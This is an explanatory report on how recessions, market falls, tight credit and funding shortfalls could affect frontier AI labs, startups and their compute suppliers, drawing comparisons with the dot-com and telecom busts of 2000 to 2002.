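# Economic downturns and frontier AI: effects on the pace of development, the number of leading labs and the pressure to deploy

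## What is an economic downturn for AI developers?

For companies that develop artificial intelligence, an economic downturn is any sustained fall in the money available to them. Possible causes include a recession, a stock-market crash, more expensive credit, or a loss of faith in AI among the people who pay for it. Frontier labs, the developers that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, spend much of their money on compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs the models. *When it all comes crashing down*, a December 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that is openly critical of the AI boom, reports that the biggest technology companies were by then each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on AI chips and data centres. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) had put a record 60% of their operating cash flow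 into such assets by June 2025.

A developer that spends this much needs either large profits from another business or willing lenders and investors. If lenders and investors stop providing enough money, AI progress might slow, some labs might fall behind the frontier, and the remaining labs might become more or less careful about what they release. The likelihood of each outcome depends a good deal on the kind of downturn.

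### Recessions, bear markets, tight credit and lost funding

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, customarily decides what counts as a recession in the United States. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee lets an extreme reading on one of these criteria make up for a weak reading on another, so it counts the slump of February to April 2020 as a recession even though it was brief. A decline in a single sector does not count, however steep, so the failure of a dozen AI companies would not be a recession if everyone else carried on hiring and spending.

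The committee also names the month in which a recession began only once it is confident, usually many months later, so a recession could be under way before it is announced. Economists therefore watch quicker indicators. The Sahm rule compares the average unemployment rate of the last three months with the lowest three-month average of the past year, and signals a recession when the gap exceeds half a percentage point. The gap stood at 0.00 on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Dec. 2* (2026). The economist James Hamilton publishes an index based only on output figures. Its latest reading, for the second quarter of 2026, was 3.5%, he reported in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

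A bear market is a fall of 20% or more in a broad share index from its last peak, and a fall of 10% is a correction. Bear markets and recessions often come together, though less reliably than investors commonly believe. Sam Stovall, a strategist at the research firm CFRA, counted twelve of each since 1948, according to CIO's *Bear Markets and Recessions Don't Always Go Together, Says Stovall* (2022). Three of the bear markets (1961, 1966 and 1987) led to no recession, and three of the recessions (1953, 1960 and 1980) had no bear market before them.

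The crash of October 1987 is the extreme case of a stock market fall without a recession. The Dow Jones index of large American companies lost 22.6% in one day, still the record, but Bernhardt and Eckblad note in *Stock Market Crash of 1987* that neither a recession nor a banking crisis followed. About a year later, the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the American central bank, observed that output had grown at an annual rate above 6% in the quarter of the crash. In the bear market of 2022, the S&P 500, the standard index of large American shares, fell 25.4% over 282 days, according to *A Textbook Non-Recessionary Bear Market* (2023) on the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense. The NBER's chronology, however, lists no recession after the one in 2020.

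Credit tightening means that lenders charge higher interest, set stricter conditions and refuse more loans. Central banks track it by surveying commercial banks. Collection Industry News' *Banks are turning cautious on lending, according to the Fed* summarises the Federal Reserve's survey for the third quarter of 2026. American banks had tightened standards for small firms and left them broadly unchanged for large and middle-sized ones, although riskier loans became more expensive for firms of every size. In the euro area, a net 9% of banks (the share that tightened minus the share that eased) reported stricter criteria for business loans, according to Cyprus Mail's *Eurozone banks tighten lending as business and housing loan demand falls* (2026). This tightening happened in a quarter when American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, the fastest in three years, according to the revised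 figure in Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). There was no bear market either, and the S&P 500 set its all-time high on 6 October, a few days after the quarter ended.

The last term, funding contraction, means a fall in the investment or lending that a group of firms actually obtains, measured in money raised per quarter or year. The lending surveys don't measure this, since they record lenders' standards rather than amounts. A funding contraction can affect one field while the rest of the economy does well. Researchers call AI's periods of scarce funding in the 1970s and 1980s "AI winters", and the second began while the American economy was growing.

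A fall in share prices may not cut a company's funding, at least not immediately, because it takes no cash out of the company's account. The fall hurts the company when it next sells shares, because each one brings in less, or when lenders take the lower price as a warning and offer worse terms. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, during a sharp fall in AI stocks. The sale was the largest of its kind on record, and the company priced it above the planned range, as Investing News Network (2026) reported. The shares dropped 11% a day after trading began, according to *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels* (Nazareth, 2026). The people who had just bought the shares bore that loss, since Anthropic already had the money from the sale.

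By these definitions, the United States in early December 2026 has a market fall and more expensive credit, but little sign yet of a recession. The S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October record on 20 November, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026), but by 4 December it had recovered enough to be up 6.6% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). The one sign of a recession is a loss of 6,000 jobs in November. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) gives reasons to discount it, chiefly that fewer people are looking for work, so some economists think the country needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. It is still early to rule out a recession, since in Stovall's count the bear markets that preceded recessions began an average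 of seven months before them.

### Three causes, and why the cause matters

Money can become scarce for AI developers for reasons unrelated to AI. In a general recession, customers cut their budgets and lenders become wary of all borrowers, so AI labs lose sales and investors, just as hotels and carmakers do.

A financial bust confined to AI starts with how companies fund construction. They build before they have the income, borrow the difference and rely on lenders to renew the loans. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that growth in demand for AI compute would require $500 billion of new data centres a year and $2 trillion of annual revenue to pay for them, and that the industry would probably fall $800 billion short. A gap like that can leave companies unable to repay or renew their loans even if every model performs as its maker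 promised, because the loans fall due before the income arrives. Something similar happened on a small scale in mid-October 2026 to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power. A chart of the rising yields on its bonds spread on social media. Its shares and bonds fell sharply, and AI stocks fell around the world, even though the chipmaker Nvidia had already agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell.

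In a technical disappointment, models improve more slowly than expected, or in ways that customers will not pay for, and investors come to doubt AI itself. The International Monetary Fund warned of this in 2025, saying that poor results on AI earnings and productivity could make technology shares fall abruptly.

Only a technical disappointment is also evidence about the technology. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI progress is about to stall. A general recession is roughly as likely in a world where AI is stalling as in a world where it is not, so its arrival should leave the estimate where it was. A bust that starts with overborrowing is close to neutral in the same way. But suppose the market falls because a new generation of models has failed to beat the last one, and suppose that such an event is three times as likely if AI is stalling. The odds then move from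 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to about 43%. (The numbers are invented; the ratio does the work.)

Whether a downturn can be blamed for slower AI progress also depends on what caused the downturn. After an ordinary recession, scarce money is a plausible reason for a slowdown, and progress should pick up when funding returns. But if the downturn followed a technical disappointment, progress slowed first and investors left because of it, so new funding might help very little.

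A fall in share prices is not enough to identify its cause, because share prices follow expected profits, which can fall because of technical progress as well as a lack of it. Several of the falls in AI stocks in 2026 followed technical advances. When Google Research released TurboQuant, a method for running models with far less memory, the shares of memory-chip makers fell because investors expected them to sell fewer chips. In July, a cheap new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had a similar effect on AI stocks more broadly. In September, AI and chip stocks fell worldwide after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. That fall does not fit neatly under any of the three causes.

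The fall of 4 December 2026 is harder to classify. It followed a *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed in RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026), that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter, largely because its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre reception. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. Even if they are right, the weak debut could mean that OpenAI made mistakes, a rival had a better product, customers were content with what they had, or current methods are reaching their limits. Only the last would be strong evidence about AI as a whole.

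The causes can also affect one another. Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the United States might already be in recession without the technology industry's spending on AI, so a bust that began in AI might spread to the wider economy. In autumn 2026, strong growth in the rest of the economy helped make financing expensive for AI companies. That growth fed inflation, which led investors to expect higher interest rates from the Federal Reserve. The yield on ten-year government bonds, a benchmark for other borrowing, reached 5.349% on 5 October, its highest since 2002.

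### The firms that the money reaches

AI startups are young firms that depend on venture capital. They build products on other developers' models or train models below the frontier. Frontier labs are financed in one of two ways. Investor-financed labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, spend more than they earn and cover the difference with money from outside investors and lenders. Anthropic's stock-market listing gave it access to more investors, but it still needs their money. Parent-financed labs, most clearly Google DeepMind, draw on the profits of the company that owns them.

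All of these rely on three kinds of supplier. Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are very large cloud companies that build data centres and rent them out. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors to everyone else.

Lenders treat these firms differently. In the European Central Bank's October survey, euro-area banks said their AI lending was more likely to go to infrastructure providers than to software developers, and they expected this preference to grow. Utkarsh Ahuja, an investor quoted by Investing News Network, worried most about businesses that must raise more capital before their existing projects produce cash. Neoclouds and investor-financed labs fit that description better than Google does.

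These groups overlap, though. Google is both a hyperscaler and the parent of a frontier lab. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI was planning to buy more of Nvidia's chips. When a supplier invests in a lab that buys its products, the supplier can lose a customer at the same time as the lab loses an investor.

### Pace, concentration and care

A downturn's effects on the pace of development, the number of leading labs and the pressure to deploy are best judged separately. Pace is how fast the most capable systems improve. One direct measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon used to double every six months and now doubles every year, the pace has halved. Another measure is growth in training compute, which is easier to connect with money but is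 an input to progress. Better algorithms can keep capability rising for a while on a fixed stock of chips, so if compute stopped growing, this measure would overstate the slowdown.

Concentration is how few developers are at the frontier. The simplest measure is the number of labs whose best model is close to the best anywhere. Another is the share of AI compute that the largest few control. These measures can also give different results. For example, five labs might remain near the frontier while four of them rent their chips from the company that owns the fifth.

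Care in deployment is the hardest to observe. Possible measures are how long a lab tests a model before release, how many of its staff work on safety, and how willing it is to delay a launch when tests go badly. Each can mislead in a downturn. A lab that lays off a tenth of every team will have fewer safety researchers even if its priorities haven't changed, so the share of staff working on safety is a better measure than the number. A lab may also postpone a model because it can't afford the chips to serve it to customers, and outsiders may find it hard to distinguish this from caution.

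A downturn can affect pace, concentration and care differently. On the worst day of the November sell-off, Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners saw data-centre building slow and funding for AI projects shrink. NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama* quoted him as still liking the hyperscalers, because they already own many of the data centres that others would now find harder to build. This was an investor's opinion, given without measurements. But if he is right, compute will grow more slowly and a few owners will hold a larger share of it, so development will slow and become more concentrated. The effect on care could go either way, because the owners would face less competition and could test for longer, but a lab that rents from them and is short of cash might release its next model early to bring in revenue.

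## How does a frontier lab's money differ from a startup's?

AI startups depend on venture capital funds. Investment firms raise these funds from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families, and use the money to buy shares in young companies. The backers generally get their money back only when another company buys a startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange, and they tend to put some of the proceeds into new funds. When acquisitions and listings become rare, the backers have less to reinvest, and some time later startups have less money available to them.

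American venture funds raised $222.4 billion in 2022 but only $74.9 billion in 2025, even during an AI boom, according to the second-quarter survey by a data company and the American venture industry's trade association (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). They raised another $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, but the money was spread very unevenly, with the average fund raising $188.1 million and the median fund $10.8 million.

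### Rounds, valuations and down rounds

A startup raises money in stages, starting with a seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. Each round pays for enough work to justify the next. In the first half of 2026, the median American seed round was $3 million, the median Series A was $19.4 million, and the median round at Series D or later was $150 million.

In each round, the founders and investors have to agree on a valuation, which is a price for the whole company. Suppose investors value a startup at $64 million, the median for a Series A in that half-year, and put in $16 million. The company is then worth $80 million and the new investors own a fifth of it. Eighteen months later it needs another $20 million. It has to sell 10% of its shares to raise that if investors now value it at $180 million, but a third if they value it at only $40 million.

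A sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one, like the sale at $40 million, is called a down round. The existing owners give up far more of the company for the same money. Employees paid partly in shares find they have earned less than they thought, and outsiders may take the lower price as a sign of trouble. Startups therefore put off raising money when prices are low, if they can. At the end of 2025, 41% of American unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion at their last valuation) had not raised money since at least 2022, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Some may not have needed to, but many would probably get a lower valuation if they tried.

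Startups typically raise enough money to last 12 to 24 months. Investors don't want to commit more before they have seen results, and founders don't want to sell more shares than necessary while the price is still low. This suits both sides in a boom. But in a two-year downturn, nearly every startup that still loses money will have to try to raise more, including those that are doing well.

### How long the cash lasts

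A startup's runway is the number of months it can operate before its cash runs out. It equals the startup's cash divided by its monthly net spending, which is spending minus revenue. A startup with $30 million and net spending of $2 million a month has 15 months of runway. If a new round takes six months to arrange, the founders have to start raising it within nine months.

A downturn can shorten this period even if the startup loses none of its cash. Suppose customers cancel orders worth $500,000 a month, which raises net spending to $2.5 million a month and cuts the runway to 12 months. If investors have also become cautious and a round now takes nine months, the founders have three months before they must start raising money, instead of nine. They can gain time by cutting costs, and reducing net spending to $1.5 million a month would extend the runway to 20 months. Wages are usually a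 large part of a startup's costs, so layoffs are the quickest way to do this.

Raising the next round is hard for many startups even in a good year. The investment firm DataTribe estimates that a strong Series A candidate now has about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago (Help Net Security, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, 2026). The number of Series A deals has been roughly flat since early 2025 while the number of seed deals has grown, so more startups are competing for about the same number of Series A rounds.

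Loans are a poor substitute for investors' money. PitchBook-NVCA recorded 1,643 loans to American venture-backed companies in 2021, 1,119 in 2025 and only 280 in the first half of 2026. Lending in that half-year was very high, at $64.7 billion, but $20 billion of it was a single refinancing for the rocket company SpaceX. Most startups therefore have so little access to credit that a downturn could not reduce it much.

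### Two labs and everybody else

Venture statistics count frontier labs together with startups, which makes venture capital look much easier for startups to raise than it is. American companies raised $319.2 billion in 2025 on PitchBook-NVCA's revised count (the first estimate was $339.4 billion), then $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The half-year total was higher than that of any full year, including the record year of 2021 (Axios, 2026), and AI companies raised 86% of it.

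Much of the increase came from two labs. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion and Anthropic $13 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI*. Together that would be about a sixth of the American total. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round and Anthropic $95 billion in two, for a combined $217 billion, or more than half of the American total.

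The two labs' share is smaller in worldwide figures, though still enormous. The data company Crunchbase counted $440 billion for the whole of 2025 and $510 billion for the first half of 2026, of which OpenAI and Anthropic took 43%, as reported by Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*. The data providers disagree about the total for the first nine months of 2026:

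- $679 billion according to Crunchbase, in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026);
- $698.3 billion according to CB Insights, in Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026);
- $728.3 billion according to the accounting firm KPMG, in newmoney's *KPMG* (2026).

The gap between the providers' highest and lowest figures is larger than the total OpenAI raised in 2025. The providers don't all count the same deals. CB Insights' list of large European deals, for example, includes $2.2 billion raised by Liverpool Football Club. It is therefore safer to make comparisons over time using one provider's figures than to mix figures from two.

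American companies raised a record $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Five deals (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the robotaxi company Waymo and the data company Databricks) made up 73% of that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). All other companies raised $72.2 billion, less than the roughly $90 billion that American companies raised in an average quarter of 2021. CB Insights also found 18% fewer deals worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, even though the total raised had doubled.

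The headline venture total can mislead anyone who uses it to detect a funding contraction. Anthropic will probably raise no more venture rounds now that it is a listed company, so the total could fall by tens of billions of dollars without any startup finding it harder to raise money. Conversely, one enormous round for a lab could hide a collapse in the number of Series A deals.

### Strategic investors and cloud credits

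Venture funds are too small to finance a frontier lab on their own. All the money American venture funds raised in the first half of 2026 would have covered only about 60% of OpenAI's March round. The labs therefore depend on asset managers, crossover funds (which mainly trade listed shares but also buy into private companies) and strategic investors.

A strategic investor is a company that wants something from the lab besides a return on its shares. It may want a customer for its chips or data centres, or the right to use the lab's models. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had a share of OpenAI's revenue and an exclusive licence to its technology. In April 2026 the two companies rewrote the agreement, capping the revenue share and ending the exclusivity, as noted by Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*. In the first half of 2026, corporate investors took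 part in only 21.1% of American venture deals, but those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money. (The second figure counts the whole of each deal, including what other investors put in.)

The announced size of a lab's funding round can be well above the cash it receives. Investors often pay in instalments, and some attach conditions. Anthropic's second round of 2026 totalled $65 billion, including $15 billion that investors had committed earlier. Part of OpenAI's $122 billion depends on specific agreements with partners, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from April 2026. Conditional money is least dependable in a downturn, when partners are most likely to want to change an agreement.

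A cloud company can also pay for its stake in a lab partly in cloud credits, which entitle the lab to use a certain amount of the company's computing power. Credits are nearly as good as cash to a lab that would have rented the computers anyway, but the lab can't use them to pay salaries or to rent computers from a rival cloud company. A lab with $10 billion in credits and $1 billion in cash could run short of money for its staff while it still had plenty of compute.

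### Compute contracts and the partners' debts

Investor-financed labs rent most of their data centres under contracts that last for years. By April 2026 OpenAI had committed to about $600 billion of future spending, mainly on chips, cloud services and data centres. The largest known contract, with the cloud company Oracle, is worth $300 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reportedly misses key growth and revenue targets* (2026). In December *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), from the German investor site AktienCheck, put the compute that OpenAI had secured at about $750 billion. These figures come from press reports, and the contracts run for different lengths of time, so dividing the total by, say, five years would not give a reliable yearly bill.

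Long-term contracts for compute protect a lab from shortages. Several labs, including Anthropic, had to ration access to their models in spring 2026 because they had too little compute, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long argued that such shortages are the biggest limit on his company's growth. But the contracts also make costs hard to cut. A startup can give up its office and lay off half its staff within weeks, but a lab that has promised to rent a data centre for several years must generally keep paying or renegotiate with a partner that may also be short of money.

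The partner is often short of money because it borrowed to build the data centre. Oracle took on heavy debt to build for OpenAI, and CoreWeave owed about $47 billion at the end of September 2026. These debts aren't counted as OpenAI's, but its rent is supposed to repay much of them. If lenders refuse to finance the next data centre, OpenAI gets less compute than it planned, even if it has plenty of cash. If OpenAI can't pay its rent, the partner still owes the lenders.

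In April the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed several revenue targets and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, worried about paying for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. In a joint statement, Altman and Friar called any suggestion that they were divided or that OpenAI was retreating from buying compute "ridiculous". After the article appeared, Oracle's shares fell by about 3.4%, CoreWeave's by between 2.8% and 6%, and those of SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, by almost 10%. A few days of share prices can't measure how exposed a company is, but investors clearly thought that OpenAI's revenue mattered to the companies that rent it compute.

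### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Nvidia's 2025 agreement to invest in OpenAI is the best-known example. Telecom equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s when they lent money to their customers.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and reports $10 billion of sales, but it has still spent $4 billion on making the chips. In effect, it has exchanged the chips for shares in the lab and made no cash profit.

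That can be a sensible trade. The lab gets chips it can put to use, and a supplier with high profit margins can afford to wait for its money. If the lab's own customers eventually pay enough, the shares will be worth more than cash would have been. But outsiders may mistake the $10 billion of sales for evidence of demand for AI, when the buyer was spending the seller's money. Microsoft also both invests in OpenAI and supplies it, mainly with computing power. It owns about a quarter of the lab and received $10 billion in revenue from it in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft could survive losing that revenue, but a smaller supplier that depended on one lab for half its sales probably could not.

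### OpenAI's forecast

An investor-financed lab's final source of money is its own customers. OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to a company presentation that the *Financial Times* saw in September. Over the five years, it forecasts $840 billion of revenue and plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Other costs come to $262 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. That would leave a gap of $278 billion for outsiders to fill, down from the $305 billion OpenAI had expected in May.

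The gap is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest revenue shortfall widens it considerably. If OpenAI's revenue over the five years came in 10% below the forecast and its spending stayed the same, the gap would grow by $84 billion, or 30%, to $362 billion. A miss of that size is quite possible. In late November 2026 OpenAI's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to AktienCheck's summary of the *Journal* report.

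OpenAI could also spend less, but it would have to cut its planned compute spending by about a third to close the gap completely. It has already signed contracts for much of that compute, and it needs some of the rest to serve the customers whose payments make up the $840 billion.

The presentation also shows the money from the March round running out in 2028, roughly two to three years after OpenAI raised it. The largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history gave OpenAI a runway only a little longer than an ordinary startup's. A lab in this position has to raise money almost as often as a startup does, and in amounts that very few investors can provide.

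### A lab with a profitable parent

Google DeepMind gets its money from Google's owner, Alphabet, which makes most of its own money from advertising and other established businesses. Alphabet's executives decide each year how much the lab receives, and they can cut its budget. But DeepMind doesn't raise funding rounds or have a valuation of its own, so it doesn't have to persuade a new group of outside investors every two years to keep it running.

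This difference has narrowed because the parents are spending so heavily. Their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, goes mostly to data centres and chips. According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), planned capex for 2026 was, as of October, $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, a total of up to $828 billion. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capex exceeded the cash their businesses produced. Some have begun to borrow more to cover the gap.

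So even Alphabet was spending more than it earned for at least a quarter. The shortfall came from building data centres, so Alphabet could return to a surplus fairly soon by building fewer of them. Microsoft's business produced almost $183 billion of cash, before capital spending, in its latest financial year. An investor-financed lab that stopped expanding would have no comparable profits from an older business to pay for its researchers and rent.

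Ownership by a large company helps a lab only if the owner has money to spare. SpaceX took over the frontier lab xAI in early 2026 in a deal worth $250 billion, so xAI no longer has to raise its own funding rounds. But SpaceX had negative free cash flow too, and it raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June. xAI therefore still depends partly on investors, through SpaceX.

### Two ways to be well-capitalised

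OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both be called well-capitalised, but their funding differs. OpenAI has a large stock of cash and promises of more. Its cash protects it however bad business is, but only until the money runs out. DeepMind can draw on its parent's profits, which come in every quarter with no end date but can shrink as soon as the parent's customers spend less.

The better position therefore depends on the length and cause of the downturn. In a nine-month recession, a lab that had just raised two years of cash might carry on as planned while a parent company with falling advertising sales cut every division's budget. If investors lost faith in AI for three years while the rest of the economy did well, the independent lab would run out of money, but the parent could keep funding its own lab. The second case is more likely to reduce the number of frontier labs, because a lab that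 runs out of cash may have to sell itself or stop training large models, while a lab with a smaller budget can usually catch up later.

The table below applies this to four shocks. The ratings are judgements based on how each group gets its money, and they cover each shock on its own, although one often leads to another. For example, a fall in the stock market can cause a shortage of venture money within a few months, because crossover funds may stop buying into private companies.

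| Group | Venture funding dries up | Credit tightens | Share prices fall | Customers spend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI startups | High: most need a new round within two years | Low: few of them can borrow much in any case | Medium: listings and takeovers bring in less, so investors offer less | High: runway shortens and weak sales put investors off |
| Investor-financed labs | High if corporate investors leave as well as venture funds; lower for Anthropic, which can sell listed shares | High: partners borrow to build the data centres that the labs rent | High: each new share brings in less money | High: revenue falls but compute contracts stay the same |
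| Parent-financed labs | Low: they raise no venture money | Low to medium: the parent borrows for part of its capex but could build less | Low at first: the parent seldom needs to sell shares, though shareholders may demand cuts | Medium: the parent's profits pay for the lab |
| Hyperscalers | Medium: some startups and labs can no longer pay for cloud services | Medium: most now borrow for part of their building | Low to medium: their stakes in labs lose value | Medium to high: new data centres earn less than planned |
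| Neoclouds | Medium to high: their largest tenants may depend on investors | Very high: they borrow before they earn and must renew the loans | High: selling shares raises less and lenders become wary | High: rent falls but debt payments do not |
| Chipmakers | Medium: labs and startups order less, directly or through cloud companies | Medium to high: many buyers pay for chips with borrowed money | Low to medium: shares they own in customers lose value | High after a delay: cloud companies cancel or postpone orders |

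## What did the dot-com and telecom busts destroy, and what survived?

The best-known funding contraction in technology, from 2000 to 2002, combined two busts. It hit the dot-coms, young companies that did business over the web and had built very little, and the telecom carriers, which had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied both busts, says in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that the dot-com bubble "did not involve very much real investment", despite its giant share prices. The carriers spent far more on physical networks and lost far more. Frontier AI has something in common with both groups, since OpenAI sells a new product at a loss, as many dot-coms did, and its partners borrow to build, as the carriers did.

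### The dot-coms

The Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 77% to 1,185 by 23 September 2002. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) puts the loss of market value at $4.4 trillion.

New money for internet companies fell even further. Investors' commitments to internet-related venture capital dropped 98%, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Stock-market listings of internet companies fell from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to none in the last quarter of 2000. But startups that acted quickly had about six months after the Nasdaq peaked to raise more money. Between April and September 2000, 27 venture-backed internet companies went public and venture funds raised another $16.5 billion.

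Investors mostly withdrew their money from internet companies rather than moving it from reckless ones to sensible ones, and Goldfarb and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why. Many venture funds in the late 1990s believed in "get big fast", the strategy of spending heavily to win customers before rivals did and worrying about profit later. Each fund saw the others making large investments and took this as evidence that large investments were wise, so the belief spread before anyone knew whether the strategy worked. After Christmas 1999, it emerged that online sales had doubled or tripled but few sellers had made money. In the model, the funds learn this first and switch to smaller projects. The people who supply the funds' money learn it later and can't tell a small project from a large one. They also know that the funds share in the gains and bear none of the losses, so after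 enough failures they stop funding projects of either size.

The paper uses a version of the model chosen to resemble what happened, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the model. It also questions whether pension funds and endowments were as ignorant as the model requires, and suggests that the model fits buyers of newly listed shares better. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could cut off funding to an AI lab with a sound business if investors couldn't distinguish that lab from labs without one.

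Dot-com companies survived the bust more often than most people remember. Goldfarb and colleagues started with 1,142 funding requests to one American venture fund. They excluded companies that had no internet revenue or never offered anything for sale, along with a few that had incomplete records, which left 788. In 2004, 48% of these were still offering the service they had described to the fund, either independently or as part of a company that had bought them.

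Dot-coms were less likely to survive than ordinary new manufacturers, about two-thirds of which last five years, but about as likely to survive as firms in other new industries. An average of about 14% of the surviving dot-coms closed each year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 15% of carmakers a year from 1900 to 1909. In 1921 alone, 30% of tyre makers closed.

The 48% comes from a single fund's post. The fund seems to have attracted slightly weaker companies than average, which lowers the figure, but companies that applied in 2001 had already survived the first year of the bust, which raises it. A separate count gave a similar result, with 55% of nearly 2,000 online business-to-business marketplaces still active two years after September 2002, according to an article that CIO Index reposted.

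Many of the companies that survived never earned the returns their investors had expected, and Goldfarb and colleagues found no sign that companies with venture money were more likely to survive. Some of the business ideas were sound even where the spending was not. The online grocer Webvan expanded quickly to be first and failed. According to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, FreshDirect refined the same business slowly from one site in Queens, New York, and it was still trading after Webvan closed.

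Amazon had pursued rapid growth as eagerly as anyone, but its timing was lucky. In February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, it sold €690 million of bonds that were due in 2010 and could be exchanged for shares. Amazon lost about $1.4 billion that year but ended it with $1.1 billion in cash and securities, more than half of which came from the bond sale. Its shares eventually fell by more than 90%, so selling new ones would have been ruinous, but it didn't need to. It cut costs and reported its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. The cash probably also reassured its suppliers. A retailer buys many of its goods on credit, and suppliers who expected a bankruptcy could have demanded payment up front.

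Google depended less on lucky timing than Amazon did because it needed less money. It raised $25 million in June 1999 and then lived mainly on advertising and on fees from other websites that used its search engine. Revenue rose from about $19 million in 2000 to $86 million in 2001 and $440 million in 2002, and the company made a profit from 2001 onwards. The bust may have helped Google, since good engineers became easier to hire and new rivals found it hard to raise money. A frontier lab that spends far more than it earns can't live on its revenue as Google did, but it can raise money early, as Amazon did and as OpenAI did in March 2026.

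### The telecom carriers

The carriers built networks for demand that did not exist. In the late 1990s, people in the industry commonly said that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic had grown at the faster rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating that rate after growth had slowed.

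In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) traced one version of the claim to an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper. That paper attributed the estimate that traffic doubled every 100 days to UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers. In another message, Odlyzko explained that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network.

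Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake in the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in six years. Odlyzko applied that growth to the known traffic of late 1994. By the end of 2000, even on a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have needed 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, when most had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000. Yet in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

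In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko compared the growth of long-distance fibre capacity with the growth of demand between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Carriers laid enough fibre to increase the total fivefold. Equipment makers also found ways to send many more colours of light down each strand, which increased the capacity of a fibre about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

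The fourfold figure follows from the growth rates of three kinds of traffic. At the end of 1997, telephone calls used 45% of long-distance bandwidth and were growing by 10% a year. Companies' private data lines used another 45% and were growing by 40% a year. The internet used the remaining 10% and was doubling annually. Four years at those rates gives almost exactly four times the original total. If internet traffic had instead grown tenfold every year, as the industry wrongly believed, total demand would have risen about 1,000-fold. Even a 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been too small, so the construction was reasonable for anyone who accepted that growth rate.

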